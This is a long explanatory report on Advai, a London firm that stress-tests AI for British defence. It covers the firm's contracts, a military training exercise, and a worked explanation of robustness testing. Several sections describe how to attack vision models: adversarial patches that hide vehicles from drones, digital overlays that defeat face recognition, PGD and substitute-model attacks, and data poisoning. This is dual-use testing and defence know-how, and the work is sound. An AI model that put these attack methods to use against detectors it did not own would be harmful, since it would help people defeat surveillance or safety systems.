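# Advai and the robustness testing of AI for British defence customers

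## What is Advai, and why does defence need AI tested for robustness?

Advai is a London company that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find how they fail. David Sully, its chief executive, and Chris Jefferson, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2020. British defence bodies have paid for much of its work since. Typically, a customer has a model that somebody else built, such as one that picks out vehicles in drone footage, and Advai searches for conditions and deliberate tricks that make it fail. People in the field call this work AI assurance, which means gathering and judging evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use.

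Advai's slogan, "We don't make AI, we break it," slightly oversimplifies its work. *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, an April 2025 case study by the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), an early funder of the company, credits Advai with printable patterns that disrupt computer vision and with a system that retrains AI models in the field. Such patterns can be used to test a detector at its owner's request, or placed on the roof of a truck to camouflage it from someone else's drone.

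### The company and its products

Carruthers (2024), in *A Look at Advai’s Assurance Techniques as Listed on CDEI*, published on Advai's own site, describes Sully as a diplomat who worked on how governments adopt technology and noticed that people talked a great deal about the benefits of AI but had little idea how it might go wrong. Jefferson was working on IT systems that manage risk in finance. The two began to build software for testing and monitoring AI models, and Carruthers says only the Ministry of Defence wanted to buy it at the time. That claim is hard to check, but the dates fit, since DASA's funding also began in 2020. Sully had spent more than ten years as a diplomat, some of it on arms control, according to Singapore FinTech Festival's *David Sully*. He and Damian Ruck, Advai's chief researcher, presented the company's work at City, University of London (2021).

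Advai sells its testing through two main pieces of software. Engineers use Versus to connect a model, run attacks and stress tests, and collect the scores. Insight presents similar results on a dashboard for managers who do not write code. Before customers use either, Advai's staff work with them to decide what needs testing, in a discovery stage called Advance. Advai's product page illustrates the dashboard with a data-privacy score of 50 per cent, which the company describes as "significant room for improvement", but the page gives no method for calculating the score.

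*Advai INSIGHTS* has a list price of £30,000 per licence per month on Digital Marketplace, the catalogue from which British public bodies buy software. According to its entry, Advai can supply staff with security clearance up to Developed Vetting, the level for people who handle the most sensitive government material, and customers can run the software on their own premises. Both matter to a defence buyer who cannot send a model or its images to an outside cloud. Advai also claims that its stress testing has "no known market equivalents", but suppliers write their own entries, and this one contains no comparison with competitors.

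Advai is small for a company with such customers. Endole's *Advai Ltd*, a commercial digest of company filings, lists 21 employees for the year to March 2025, six more than the year before. Net assets rose by 17 per cent to £746,480, but cash in the bank fell by more than half to £143,760 and liabilities more than doubled to about £428,000. One Insight licence held for a full year at list price would bring in £360,000, nearly half of its net assets, so winning or losing a single contract could change its finances considerably. The digest gives no turnover figure, so the share of income from defence is unknown. CorpSignals' *Advai Ltd*, a similar digest from May 2026, lists 15 employees, which matches Endole's figure for the year to March 2024 and is probably out of date.

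Sully and Jefferson still control the company, each with a stake of 25 per cent or more, and Endole lists four shareholders. A third director, Jonathan Luff, joined in October 2022, according to Companies House's *People for ADVAI LTD (12540124)*, and resigned in December 2025. Advai issued new shares in February and July 2025. These could have gone to outside investors, staff taking up options or founders putting in more of their own money, and there appears to be no public announcement of a funding round or takeover that would show which.

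Defence is no longer Advai's only market. The FCA (2026), which regulates British financial services, uses Advai as technical partner for AI Live Testing, a programme in which firms try out AI applications under the regulator's supervision. A second group of eight firms, including Barclays and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Advai works on much the same problem for banks as for armies, but the military version is easier to picture.

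### How a drone comes to read a van as a tree

Sully's example in the DASA case study is a drone that misclassifies a van as a tree, or fails to detect a vehicle at all. The fault lies in the object detector, a model that finds objects in an image, draws a box round each and names its class. Engineers train the model on a large number of labelled pictures instead of writing rules for what a van looks like. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the boxes and names are mostly right. The trained model can be very good at matching visual patterns, but it has no separate understanding that a van is a solid object with wheels that somebody drove there. A change in the pattern can therefore change its answer even when a person would still see the same van.

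A missed vehicle is the worse error, because it leaves nothing to check. An operator watching the live picture may spot the van anyway, but one who receives only a list of detected vehicles will not, and neither will a drone that uses the detector to choose where to fly next. Sully says this might happen, and DASA reports no such incident. Still, the set-up is ordinary, and the armed forces are buying more of this kind of software. Ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* that another British company, Arondite, would help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, including in difficult conditions on the front line.

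The detector may miss the van simply because of the weather. If the training pictures came from clear days, fog takes the model outside what it has learned. Low sun, a noisy camera, a steep angle or an unfamiliar make of van can do the same. Advai calls these natural vulnerabilities and, in its entry on operational boundaries in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes them as failures that a person could guess at in advance. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data "out-of-sample" or "out-of-distribution". Nobody intends the failure, and the remedies are fairly plain. One is to collect foggy pictures and retrain the model. Another is to find out how much fog the model can handle and keep the drone on the ground when the fog is thicker. A model's operating boundary is the range of conditions in which it has been shown to perform acceptably.

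Alternatively, the van's owner may have caused the error on purpose. Someone who knows that drones are overhead can look for a pattern to paint or print on the roof that pushes the detector towards the wrong answer. An input altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output is an adversarial example, and a printable pattern that does this in the physical world is an adversarial patch. A passer-by may see only an oddly decorated van. The attacker does not need to break into the drone's software. *ADVAI LTD*, the company's supplier entry on Digital Marketplace, defines adversarial AI as deceiving or disrupting a system "using only the inputs" to it. In data poisoning, by contrast, an attacker tampers with the pictures from which a model learns.

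Text models have the same weakness. The AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) describes Advai's work with a scam-checking service. The concern is that a scammer could make small changes to a message that lead the system to rate it as legitimate, without the recipient noticing anything odd.

An AI detector can miss a van because of fog or sabotage, but testing for each requires different evidence. Suppose a detector finds 95 out of 100 vans in light fog. Over many flights in light fog, it should miss about one van in twenty, and a commander can plan around that. That figure doesn't predict how many vans it will miss once an opponent has found a pattern that hides them, because he will put the pattern on every van he owns. Average performance is informative when conditions vary by chance, but when an opponent chooses them, the tester has to search for the worst case, much as the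 opponent would.

Robustness covers both concerns. It is how well a model keeps performing when its inputs differ, by accident or by design, from those it was built for. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of right answers on a fixed set of test pictures. Advai points out that developers mostly tune their systems for accuracy, and that an accuracy score holds only for the test data and the moment of the test. A model can score very well on pictures taken on clear days and still be useless in November weather.

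In *TechWatch Live Q&A*, an interview for the British defence technology company QinetiQ, Sully called adversarial AI "only a small part" of robustness and pointed to the drop in performance that customers see when a newly deployed system meets data unlike its training data. He also argued that Advai's tools can find weaknesses without anyone first having to guess where they are. Carruthers claims that, for language models, Advai's attacks also reveal potential causes of natural failure. That may well be true of some weaknesses, such as when a model relies on a weak cue that either fog or a printed pattern would disrupt. But each model needs its own evidence, because a detector may cope with bad weather and still be fooled by a well-made adversarial patch.

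Before testing a system against an attacker, testers need a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the van example, the attacker might want the vehicle to go undetected from above, know roughly what sort of detector the drone carries, and be able to repaint the roof but not touch the drone. If any of these conditions changes, the test must change too. Getting the van labelled as an ambulance is harder than getting it missed. An attacker who can alter the digital image pixel by pixel has a far easier task than one who can only use paint, because paint has to work from many heights and in changing light.

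The tester's access to a model should depend on what the attacker knows. In white-box testing, the tester can see the model's internal parameters and calculate which change to the image would do the most damage. In black-box testing, the tester can only submit images and see the outputs, so has to work by trial and inference. Advai's *Research overview* offers comparisons of models using either method, and Sully told DASA that the company can create adversarial textures with both.

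Whether black-box or white-box tests are more realistic depends on the case. An enemy would not normally have the parameters of a British military detector, which makes black-box tests more realistic. But the enemy might capture a drone carrying the detector, or the supplier might have built the detector on a model that anyone can download. White-box tests are usually more thorough, and a developer who owns the model has good reason to allow them. A buyer comparing products from different suppliers may only have black-box access, because suppliers keep their parameters secret.

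### The public bodies around Advai

The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) funds early-stage technology for defence and security. From 2020 it paid for several Advai projects, starting with ways to attack and defend models that process images and language. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, worked with Advai on printed patterns that fool vision systems. By April 2025 a second phase, directly between Dstl and Advai, was nearly complete.

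DASA's case study is good evidence of who paid for what, but weaker evidence that Advai is a "UK leader" in AI safety, because DASA is describing the success of its own investment and relies heavily on quotations from Sully. The case study also dates the explosion of generative AI to 2021, although ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, so it is hard to tell from this account how much of a head start Advai had.

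Three other bodies are involved in the buying and use of AI. The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) is the Ministry of Defence unit that enables and speeds the use of AI across defence. It worked with Advai to develop the AI Model Arena, a platform that puts suppliers' models through common tests. The DAIC's *Launching the AI Model Arena* names two more of Advai's partners. One is the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a Home Office unit that works on public-sector data problems. ACE and Advai had earlier helped the Royal Navy test several suppliers' models side by side. The other is the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), through which the government invests in companies whose technology has both security and civilian uses. NSSIF was a partner in developing the Arena, but that does not show that it has invested in Advai.

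## What has British defence paid Advai to do?

The firmest figures for Advai's defence work come from two contracts with Dstl, worth £610,849 between them before VAT. Both paid for research into ways of fooling computer vision. Advai has also trained soldiers, tested other companies' models and won a place in a £17.5 million award, but no public document appears to show what it earned from any of that. In rough date order, the record looks like this:

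| Work | Buyer or organiser | Dates | Value | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defences for vision and language models | DASA | From 2020 | No figure in DASA's case study | Attack research |
| "One shot" attack on computer vision | Dstl, for a DASA project | 5 September 2022 to 19 September 2023 | £296,415 | Attack research |
| Physical adversarial patches | Dstl, for a DASA project | 24 January to 30 December 2023 | £314,434 | Attack research |
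| Defence Cyber Marvel exercise | Army Cyber Association | Reported February 2024 | No fee mentioned | Training |
| Second phase of the patch work | Dstl | Nearly complete in April 2025 | Unknown | Attack research |
| System for retraining models in the field | Not named | By April 2025 | Unknown | Product development |
| Side-by-side trial of suppliers' models | Royal Navy, with ACE | Before the AI Model Arena | Unknown | Testing |
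| AI Model Arena | DAIC, with NSSIF | Pilot at launch | Unknown | Testing |
| Data science support | Ministry of Defence, for the DAIC | Awarded December 2025 | Unknown share of £17.5 million | Advice |

### The first projects

The earliest work was on attacks and defences for models that process images and language. DASA describes its aim as confusing an AI system without a person noticing anything, and presents the results as tools for finding weaknesses. This work is the hardest to price because the case study gives neither project titles nor sums. If DASA published the sums, they should be in its yearly lists for 2020–21 and 2021–22. The update log of DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funding* (2017) shows that it has revised both lists more than once, so an old copy of either could omit a contract.

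### Two contracts to build attacks

On 5 September 2022 the research agency Dstl awarded Advai a contract for £296,415, to run until 19 September 2023 (Contracts Finder, 2022). A second, for £314,434, ran from 24 January to 30 December 2023 (Contracts Finder, 2023). Both notices on Contracts Finder, the government website where public bodies post their contracts, have the same description, "DASA Contract - Published for transparency purposes only", which doesn't specify the research being bought.

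Dstl also published a schedule of requirements for each contract, and the headings identify the projects. The heading of Dstl's *Schedule 2* for the first contract refers to DASA project ACC2029946, a proposal to create a "One Shot" adversarial attack against computer vision systems. The heading of Dstl's *Schedule 2* for the second refers to ACC2029943, a proposal to create physical adversarial patches. DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* for 2022–23 lists both projects under the same reference numbers and at the same prices, to the pound. These matches establish which contract paid for which project. They also show that the DASA entries and the Dstl contracts record the same money, so adding them together would credit Advai with £1.2 million, twice the true figure.

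Both projects were part of the first cycle of Rapid Impact, a DASA funding strand, and both notices have the same closing date, 27 April 2022. The cycle funded seven projects, including an unfolding space telescope and a laser filter to make tanks harder to see. Advai's two projects received 31 per cent of the roughly £2 million available. Contracts Finder classes the procedure as open to any interested supplier, but that probably does not mean that several companies competed to build the same attack. Dstl calls each project a "proposal" in its headings, which suggests that Advai brought the ideas and had to persuade DASA to fund them.

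Neither Dstl nor DASA explains "one shot". It could mean an attack that calculates its change to an image in a single step, rather than through many small corrections. It could also mean an attack that has to work at the first attempt, with no chance to try variations on the target. The second meaning would interest a soldier more, since soldiers get no practice runs against an enemy drone, but the title fits either.

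Each schedule has a table of five deliverables. Dstl has blacked out the specification, delivery date and price of every one and left only the quantity, which is always one. The purchase order for the first contract, from Dstl (2022), has five lines with the same details missing. A deliverable could be a written report, a piece of software, a batch of printed patterns or a demonstration at Porton Down, the Dstl site near Salisbury that is the delivery address on the order. The redactions are labelled with the Freedom of Information Act but no particular exemption, so it is impossible to tell whether Dstl was protecting a military method or just Advai's pricing.

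The public papers on this £610,849 of research do not show which models Advai attacked. They might have been military detectors or ones that anybody can download. The papers also do not show how Dstl judged success or whether the attacks worked outside a laboratory.

The purpose is ambiguous too. DASA's case study mostly presents the attacks as a way to find a detector's weaknesses, but the contract titles, which mention creating an attack and manipulating vision systems, would fit camouflage at least as well. Dstl may well have wanted both, since they require much the same research until someone decides how to use the result.

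The two contracts were worth about £38,000 a month over the nearly 16 months from the start of the first to the end of the second. That would pay some of the salaries at a company of about 15 people, but Advai would still need other customers.

### Teaching soldiers to break a detector

Six weeks after the patch contract ended, Advai described attack work as a change from its normal business. It had been an examiner at Defence Cyber Marvel 2024, a cyber warfare training competition organised by the Army Cyber Association. Carruthers (2024) reports in *Advai enlisted to teach Army Adversarial AI* that more than 1,000 people took part, from the British armed forces, the Metropolitan Police, the Department for Work and Pensions, and the forces of countries including South Korea, Japan and India. Sully said the company usually helps customers prevent AI failures or defend against attacks, and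 that his team "enjoyed sitting on the other side of the fence for a change".

The remark is slightly odd, because Advai had spent the previous 16 months under contract to create attacks. It makes more sense if Sully regards an attack built for Dstl as a way of finding faults and only an attack on an enemy's model as changing sides. Still, it does not mean that Advai's defence work had been mainly defensive until then, since the only two contracts from that period with a known price were for attacks.

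In the exercise, the teams had an enemy laptop containing object detection and face recognition models, which the enemy could use to pick out allied bases, equipment and people automatically. The teams had to work out how to use this find to their advantage. Advai taught them how to make such a model fail and how to stop their own models from failing in the same way. The laptop gave the teams something close to white-box access, which is the attacker's best case. The premise is reasonable because forces do capture equipment, but they can't count on it.

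*Advai's Day Out Teaching the Military how to Exploit AI Vulnerabilities* (Carruthers, 2024) describes a live demonstration of Advai's technology, given on stage by Captain Abbygayle Kirtley, one of the organisers. Kirtley first set up a model to recognise a few audience members on a live video feed and track each face with a box. She then used Advai's method to create an overlay, a faint pattern of pixel changes, and adjusted it until the model could no longer recognise them. With the overlay switched on, the boxes disappeared, but the picture looked the same to the people in the room. Carruthers imagines a general with no technical background seeing the box round his own face vanish and immediately understanding what an enemy could do with such a camera.

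This sounds like an effective way to teach, but it is weak evidence about military systems because Kirtley had advantages that an opponent would rarely have. She had just set up the model, and she could alter the image between the camera and the model. Someone walking past an enemy camera cannot edit the video. They could wear or hold up a printed pattern, but that is much harder to get right than a digital change. Dstl was paying for physical patches under a separate contract from the "one shot" attack, although the titles alone do not show whether that attack was purely digital.

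Carruthers adds that Advai's researchers have attacked all kinds of AI systems and "have never once failed to find an exploitable weakness". The article doesn't specify how many systems they attacked or what counted as a weakness. If a single altered image that fools the model is enough, the record is unsurprising, since attackers with full access to an ordinary vision model can usually find one. The record would be remarkable, and would deserve a proper write-up, if a real opponent could exploit each weakness from outside the system.

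Kirtley praised Advai's part in the exercise and said that it let "everybody" leave with critical knowledge of adversarial AI. Neither of Carruthers's articles mentions a fee, so this may have been paid work, a favour to a customer or marketing. The same goes for Advai's demonstration to the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, at Wellington Barracks in London on 26 March 2025. DASA's case study, published six days later, includes a photograph of the two ministers on the visit with Admiral Tony Radakin, then the Chief of the Defence Staff, but does not describe what Advai showed them. The visit is evidence of Advai's access to senior people, but provides very little evidence about whether its technology works.

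### Work without a published price

Advai's DASA money is much harder to trace after 2023, because in the last quarter of the 2023–24 financial year DASA began publishing a total for each competition instead of the winners' names and projects. For example, DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* for April to June 2024 lists £1,575,000 for one cycle of its open call, out of £10,297,000 for the quarter. For the same quarter of 2025, DASA reports £4,991,000, again without naming any suppliers. Advai could have received some of this money or none.

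The second phase of the patch work, which DASA reported as nearly complete in April 2025, falls in this period. The £314,434 contract was due to end in December 2023, so the second phase presumably had its own contract or an extension. No published notice appears to match either, and the case study contains no price for the second phase.

There is even less information about the system that retrains AI models in the field. DASA mentions it once, in half a sentence of the case study's opening summary, and describes it as automatic. DASA does not name a customer or project, or indicate whether the system was a prototype or something soldiers had used.

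A detector trained on summer pictures of Salisbury Plain will meet different vehicles, weather and ground wherever the army sends it. A unit that could retrain it on the spot would not have to wait for the supplier to send a new version, but doing so would be difficult. The system would need fresh pictures of the new conditions and, with ordinary training methods, a person or program to label them. After training, it would need to check that the model still found the vehicles it could find before as reliably. An opponent who guessed that the drone was collecting training data might also plant misleading objects for it to photograph, which would be a form of data poisoning.

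Field retraining also complicates the testing that Advai sells. Once somebody retrains a model, its old test score no longer describes it reliably. A unit that retrained its detector every week would also need to test it every week, preferably without a contractor. Advai may have designed retraining and testing to work together, but DASA does not say so in its half-sentence.

### The £17.5 million award

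The largest figure linked to Advai, £17.5 million excluding VAT, is the total for an award to five suppliers, which the Ministry of Defence announced on 16 December 2025. Each supplier has one part, or "lot", of the work. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025) lists Capgemini for AI data and technology, Deloitte for AI assurance, Applied Data Science Partners for generative AI, Rowden Technologies for "battlespace advantage", and Advai for data science. There is no breakdown by lot, and no reason to assume that the lots are equal. An equal split would give Advai £3.5 million, more than five times its two Dstl contracts put together.

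The award may not guarantee Advai any money. In its notice, the ministry classes the award as a framework agreement, under which a buyer typically sets terms and a maximum value, then orders work as needed. The notice also refers to single-supplier contracts, so the exact arrangement is unclear.

The ministry was buying "client-side" technical support for programmes run by the DAIC. That normally means specialists who work for the buyer, helping officials decide what they need and judge what suppliers offer. It is a kind of advice, although data science can also include building things. The sentence describing Advai's lot breaks off after the words "and a Data Science". Other parts of the form look careless too. The number given for an earlier notice, 2010/S 123-123456, is plainly a placeholder. A single entry records that none of the five winners is a small or medium-sized enterprise, although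 DASA's list for 2022–23 classes both Advai and Rowden as small. Price is the only award criterion on the form, but given these errors, the ministry may also have used other criteria to choose among the 49 tenders.

The ministry awarded the assurance lot to Deloitte, although Advai specialises in AI assurance. The ministry has not published who bid for which lot, so it is unclear whether Advai bid for that lot and lost or did not bid for it.

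Deloitte also won a smaller contract close to Advai's field. Dstl and the DAIC wanted advice on an "AI Passport", a common set of standards for fitting AI into military equipment in Britain, Australia and the United States, the members of the AUKUS security pact. According to Contracts Finder (2025), Deloitte was the sole supplier under the £180,000 contract, which covered 4 August 2025 to 31 March 2026. The notice gives no sign that Advai was involved, though it may have contributed informally or as a subcontractor.

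### How much of this was testing?

Most of the work with a documented purpose is attack research. It accounts for all of the £610,849 and for the second phase of the patch work, and it was at least half of the first DASA projects, which also covered defences. Attack research needs a model to attack, so all of these projects loosely involved testing a system. But a researcher developing a new attack usually picks a convenient target, often a public model that other researchers have used, because the aim is to learn about the attack. A product test examines a particular model that somebody wants to buy or use, to find out whether it is good enough. The titles of the two Dstl contracts describe attack research.

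Only the Royal Navy trial and the later AI Model Arena are clearly tests of products. In both, Advai helped defence bodies compare models that several suppliers were offering to defence, at a stage when a buyer is still choosing. A model should have fuller testing after the Arena and before deployment. When the Defence AI Centre announced the Arena, it gave no contract value for either project.

No public document appears to describe Advai testing an AI system that British forces were already using. The laptop models at Defence Cyber Marvel belonged to a fictional enemy, and Kirtley's face recogniser existed only for a talk. Advai may still have tested a system in service. If another contractor or a body such as ACE paid Advai, a Ministry of Defence notice need not mention the company. Dstl would also have good reason to keep secret any list of ways to defeat a working military detector,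 so the lack of public documents is weak evidence either way.

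## How does a robustness test work, step by step?

Suppose the army is thinking of buying the object detector used in the drone that mistakes a van for a tree. It has given a tester the model and a set of aerial photographs. The tester has to find out when the detector stops working and report the answer in a form a commander can use.

Advai describes its version of this test in *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry*, another entry in the OECD's catalogue. The company alters images in natural ways, then in hostile ones, and looks for failures. According to its Digital Marketplace listing, the stress tests are automated and customers can supply their own models and data. Neither page specifies the images, the size of the attacks, the measure of performance or the pass mark, so another laboratory could not repeat the test. There may be no standard version to publish, since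 Carruthers describes successful assurance, for now, as "highly customised". But the main steps are common across the field, and academic papers describe them in much more detail.

### The use, the pictures and the ordinary score

The tester first defines how the system will be used, because "find vehicles" is too vague to test. A better requirement would be to find at least 90 per cent of vans, in daylight, from heights of 100 to 300 metres, with no more than one false alarm in every five boxes. These figures are invented, and the customer should choose the real ones. Advai comes close to saying so in *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study on the government's website. It says that customers need in-house expertise to match the failures that a test finds to the risk they will accept.

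The pictures should resemble what the drone will see, and the developer must not have trained the model on them, or the test will partly measure memorisation. The labels need checking too. *Assuring Computer Vision in the Security Industry* (Carruthers, 2023) describes Advai's work for a confidential client whose detector had to cope with busy, low-quality scenes. Advai screened the client's labelled training pictures and found poor balance between kinds of object, and misleading labels that had made the model worse.

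A poor choice of test images can also make a detector seem more robust than it is. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) studied six families of detector that accept object names as text, and measured how much accuracy they kept when the images lost detail. Under heavy pixelation, the detectors kept about 60 per cent of their accuracy on a collection called ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the large, isolated objects in ODinW-13. About 10 per cent of the objects in that collection fit in a 32-by-32-pixel square, against 42 per cent in COCO. A van seen from 300 metres up may well fit in that square, so a tester who used ODinW-13 would probably overestimate the drone's robustness.

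The tester then runs the detector on the unaltered pictures. A box is correct if it has the right name and sufficiently overlaps the box marking the real van. The overlap must commonly be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose the pictures contain 100 vans and the detector draws 115 boxes, of which 92 are correct. Its recall, the share of vans it found, is 92 per cent. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 80 per cent. Engineers can trade one for the other by changing how confident the detector must be before it draws a box. Researchers therefore often report mean average precision (mAP), which combines both over many confidence settings and all kinds of object. mAP is good for ranking models, but a commander who worries about missed vans needs the recall for vans.

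### Making the weather worse

Advai's natural tests include changes to camera noise, lighting and rotation. Software can make these changes to existing pictures, so the tester doesn't need to fly a drone to take new ones. The existing labels still apply, but if an image is rotated, the tester must rotate its bounding boxes too. The tester usually worsens one condition in small steps and reruns the detector at each step. *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, a tutorial for the NRTK software toolkit, shows users how to do this with aerial pictures.

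Detectors with similar scores on clean pictures can score very differently on degraded ones. In tests by Pathak and colleagues, the largest version of YOLO-World scored 47.5 mAP on clean COCO pictures and GLIP-T scored 46.6. After pixelation, YOLO-World fell to 12.6 and GLIP-T to 26.2. More accurate models did tend to be more robust, but a buyer choosing between these two by their clean scores would have picked the one that did worse on pixelated pictures.

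Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, looked for the point at which a detector first fails. They took 60 pictures from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, and simulated seven conditions at strengths from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 2.5. For each picture, they recorded the lowest strength at which the detector gave the main object a different name or moved its box too far. The averages, in per cent, show how much of each condition four public detectors could take:

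| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Rain | 62.1 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Snow | 36.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| Shadow | 51.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 10.4 |
| Sun flare | 84.4 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Extra brightness | 100.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Darkness | 98.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Overall | 71.9 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 39.6 |

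Faster R-CNN did best in every condition, but its overall score of 71.9 is a poor guide to its performance in snow, where it failed at about half that strength. YOLOv11s, the newer of the two YOLO models, did barely better than the older one.

Pettersen and Zhu suggest that it is dangerous to rely on Faster R-CNN in fog above 70 per cent. That limit is too generous because it is an average, with a standard deviation of 18 points, so the detector failed in thinner fog on many pictures. A cautious tester would look for the fog strength at which, say, 95 per cent of the pictures still pass. The percentages are also settings in image-editing software, so somebody would have to match them to visibility in metres before anyone could apply the limit to real fog.

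The simulation has other weaknesses. All four detectors' confidence dropped sharply at the first 2.5 per cent of snow, then rose again as the snow got heavier, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the software. They also scored only the best-recognised object in each picture, so a detector could miss every distant van and still pass.

When Advai finds that a model performs poorly in fog, it may advise the customer to add artificial fog to the training pictures. Pettersen and Zhu tried a similar remedy on a racing team's detector for track cones. Extra training on simulated conditions raised its overall score from 83.9 to 89.6 per cent, mostly because of sun flare and brightness. In snow, however, the best retrained model scored 69.7, down from 72.4, and further rounds of training brought no overall gain.

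### Attacking the pixels

Weather tests cover only the conditions somebody thought of. Digital attacks come closer to what Sully called "chaos-testing" in his QinetiQ interview. The tester limits how far the picture may change, and a computer looks for the most damaging change within that limit.

The search uses the machinery of training. During training, a number called the loss measures how far the model's answer is from the right one, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the loss smaller. An attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture to make the loss bigger. To keep the picture looking the same, the tester lets no pixel change by more than a small amount, ε (epsilon). The task is to find an altered picture x′ that will

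maximise L(f(x′), y), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where x is the original picture, f is the model, y is the right answer and L is the loss. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of the field, give the name L∞ distance to this measure of change. It is the largest change to any one pixel, however many pixels change.

A simple model shows why tiny changes can matter. It takes a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the model labels the picture "van". For one picture, the total is 0.6.

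An attacker now changes every pixel by 0.01, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where the weight is negative. (Assume that no pixel is already too close to black or white.) Each pixel lowers the total by only 0.0001, but all 10,000 push in the same direction:

0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0

The total falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the answer is no longer "van". A change of just over 0.006 per pixel would have been enough. Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.01, a hundredth as much as the attack, because most of its effects on the total cancel out. A detector can therefore pass a camera-noise test comfortably and still fail under an attack that is no easier to see.

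In this model, one step is enough because each pixel always has the same effect. In a real detector, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the best direction changes as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. It moves every pixel a small distance, α, in the harmful direction. If that takes a pixel more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from black to white, the computer moves it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection". The computer then calculates a new gradient and repeats:

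x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) ]

Here x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the picture after t steps, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, "sign" keeps only the direction of each change, and Π is the projection. The word "descent" comes from methods for making a quantity smaller, which is confusing because the attack moves towards a higher loss.

The extra steps can make an attack much more effective. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, attacked ConvNeXt-L, a model that names the main object in a picture, on ten kinds of object that it had recognised with 100 per cent accuracy. A single-step attack reduced its accuracy to 89.4 per cent, while PGD, with the same limit of ε = 0.1, reduced it to 8.4 per cent. A tester who tried only the single-step attack would have approved a model that PGD almost always defeats. Even PGD may not find the most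 damaging change within the limit.

PGD needs white-box access, but a black-box tester can attack a substitute model and hope that the altered pictures also fool the real one. Gupta and Passerone used ConvNeXt as the substitute for ImageBind, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers for other software to use. The attack cut the accuracy of a classifier that used ImageBind's output from 100 to 74.8 per cent.

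For an object detector, the tester must also choose which type of error to cause. The loss has separate terms for missed objects, wrong labels and misplaced boxes, and an opponent trying to hide a van cares mostly about the first. Advai's OECD entry does not specify the loss, ε or the number of steps.

One published Advai test does give the size of the change. *Uncovering the Vulnerabilities of Object Detection Models* (Carruthers, 2024) describes work sponsored by the National Cyber Security Centre, in which Advai attacked five open-source detectors using COCO pictures. The attack changed each pixel by 1 per cent of its range, as in the simple model above. DETR held up best and YOLOv5 worst, with Faster R-CNN in between. Carruthers shows scores only in charts and does not say how many steps the attack took. Gupta and Passerone's results suggest that the number of steps could matter a great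 deal.

In the OECD entry, Advai also calls these attacks "a reliable method of assessing general robustness to natural vulnerabilities", but "reliable" is too strong a word for the evidence. Advai's reasoning is that a tester can constrain the search. Presumably, if the computer may change only lighting and rotation, it will find the worst combination of the two. A little evidence supports Advai, since Faster R-CNN beat YOLOv5 both under Advai's attack and in Pettersen and Zhu's simulated weather. But that is one pair of models, and the two teams used different pictures. Pettersen and Zhu also say that adversarial examples do not usually resemble bad weather, and Gupta and Passerone cite research in which training a model to resist attacks made it worse on some kinds of unfamiliar natural image.

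### Two models with the same average

The next table has invented figures for the share of vans that two detectors find:

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 96% | 90% |
| Fog | 90% | 78% |
| Camera noise | 88% | 76% |
| Digital attack, ε = 0.01 | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 71% | 71% |

A mountain rescue team should buy Model A, because it does well in fog and the team has no opponent who would tamper with the video. An army that does face such an opponent might prefer Model B, although a detector that misses 60 per cent of vans is hardly safe. The average hides this choice, and it also depends on how many tests of each kind the tester included. If the tester adds a low-sun test in which Model A finds 88 per cent of vans and Model B finds 76, Model A moves ahead without any change to either model, by an average of 74 to 72.

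Model B resists attack better, but it scores six points lower on a clear day. Advai warns in its OECD entry that better resilience may reduce accuracy.

### Drawing the boundary

The tester sets an operating boundary by comparing the results with the original requirement. Suppose the drone's detector finds 92 per cent of vans in clear air, 91 per cent at a fog setting of 10, 90 per cent at 20 and 81 per cent at 30. The customer asked for 90 per cent, so the boundary in fog is 20. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* recommends scenarios that approach or go beyond the intended limits. Here, the test at 30 shows that detection drops sharply past the boundary, so the drone needs a margin of safety and the customer might ground it at 15.

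Bad conditions often occur together. A detector may cope with thin fog or dusk alone, but not with thin fog at dusk. Seven conditions at ten strengths each make ten million combinations, so the tester can try only a sample, and the boundary will have gaps. In its case study on the government's website, Advai admits that adversarial testing "is not exhaustive". It also claims there that the testing confirms "the precise conditions" in which a system will be unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with that admission.

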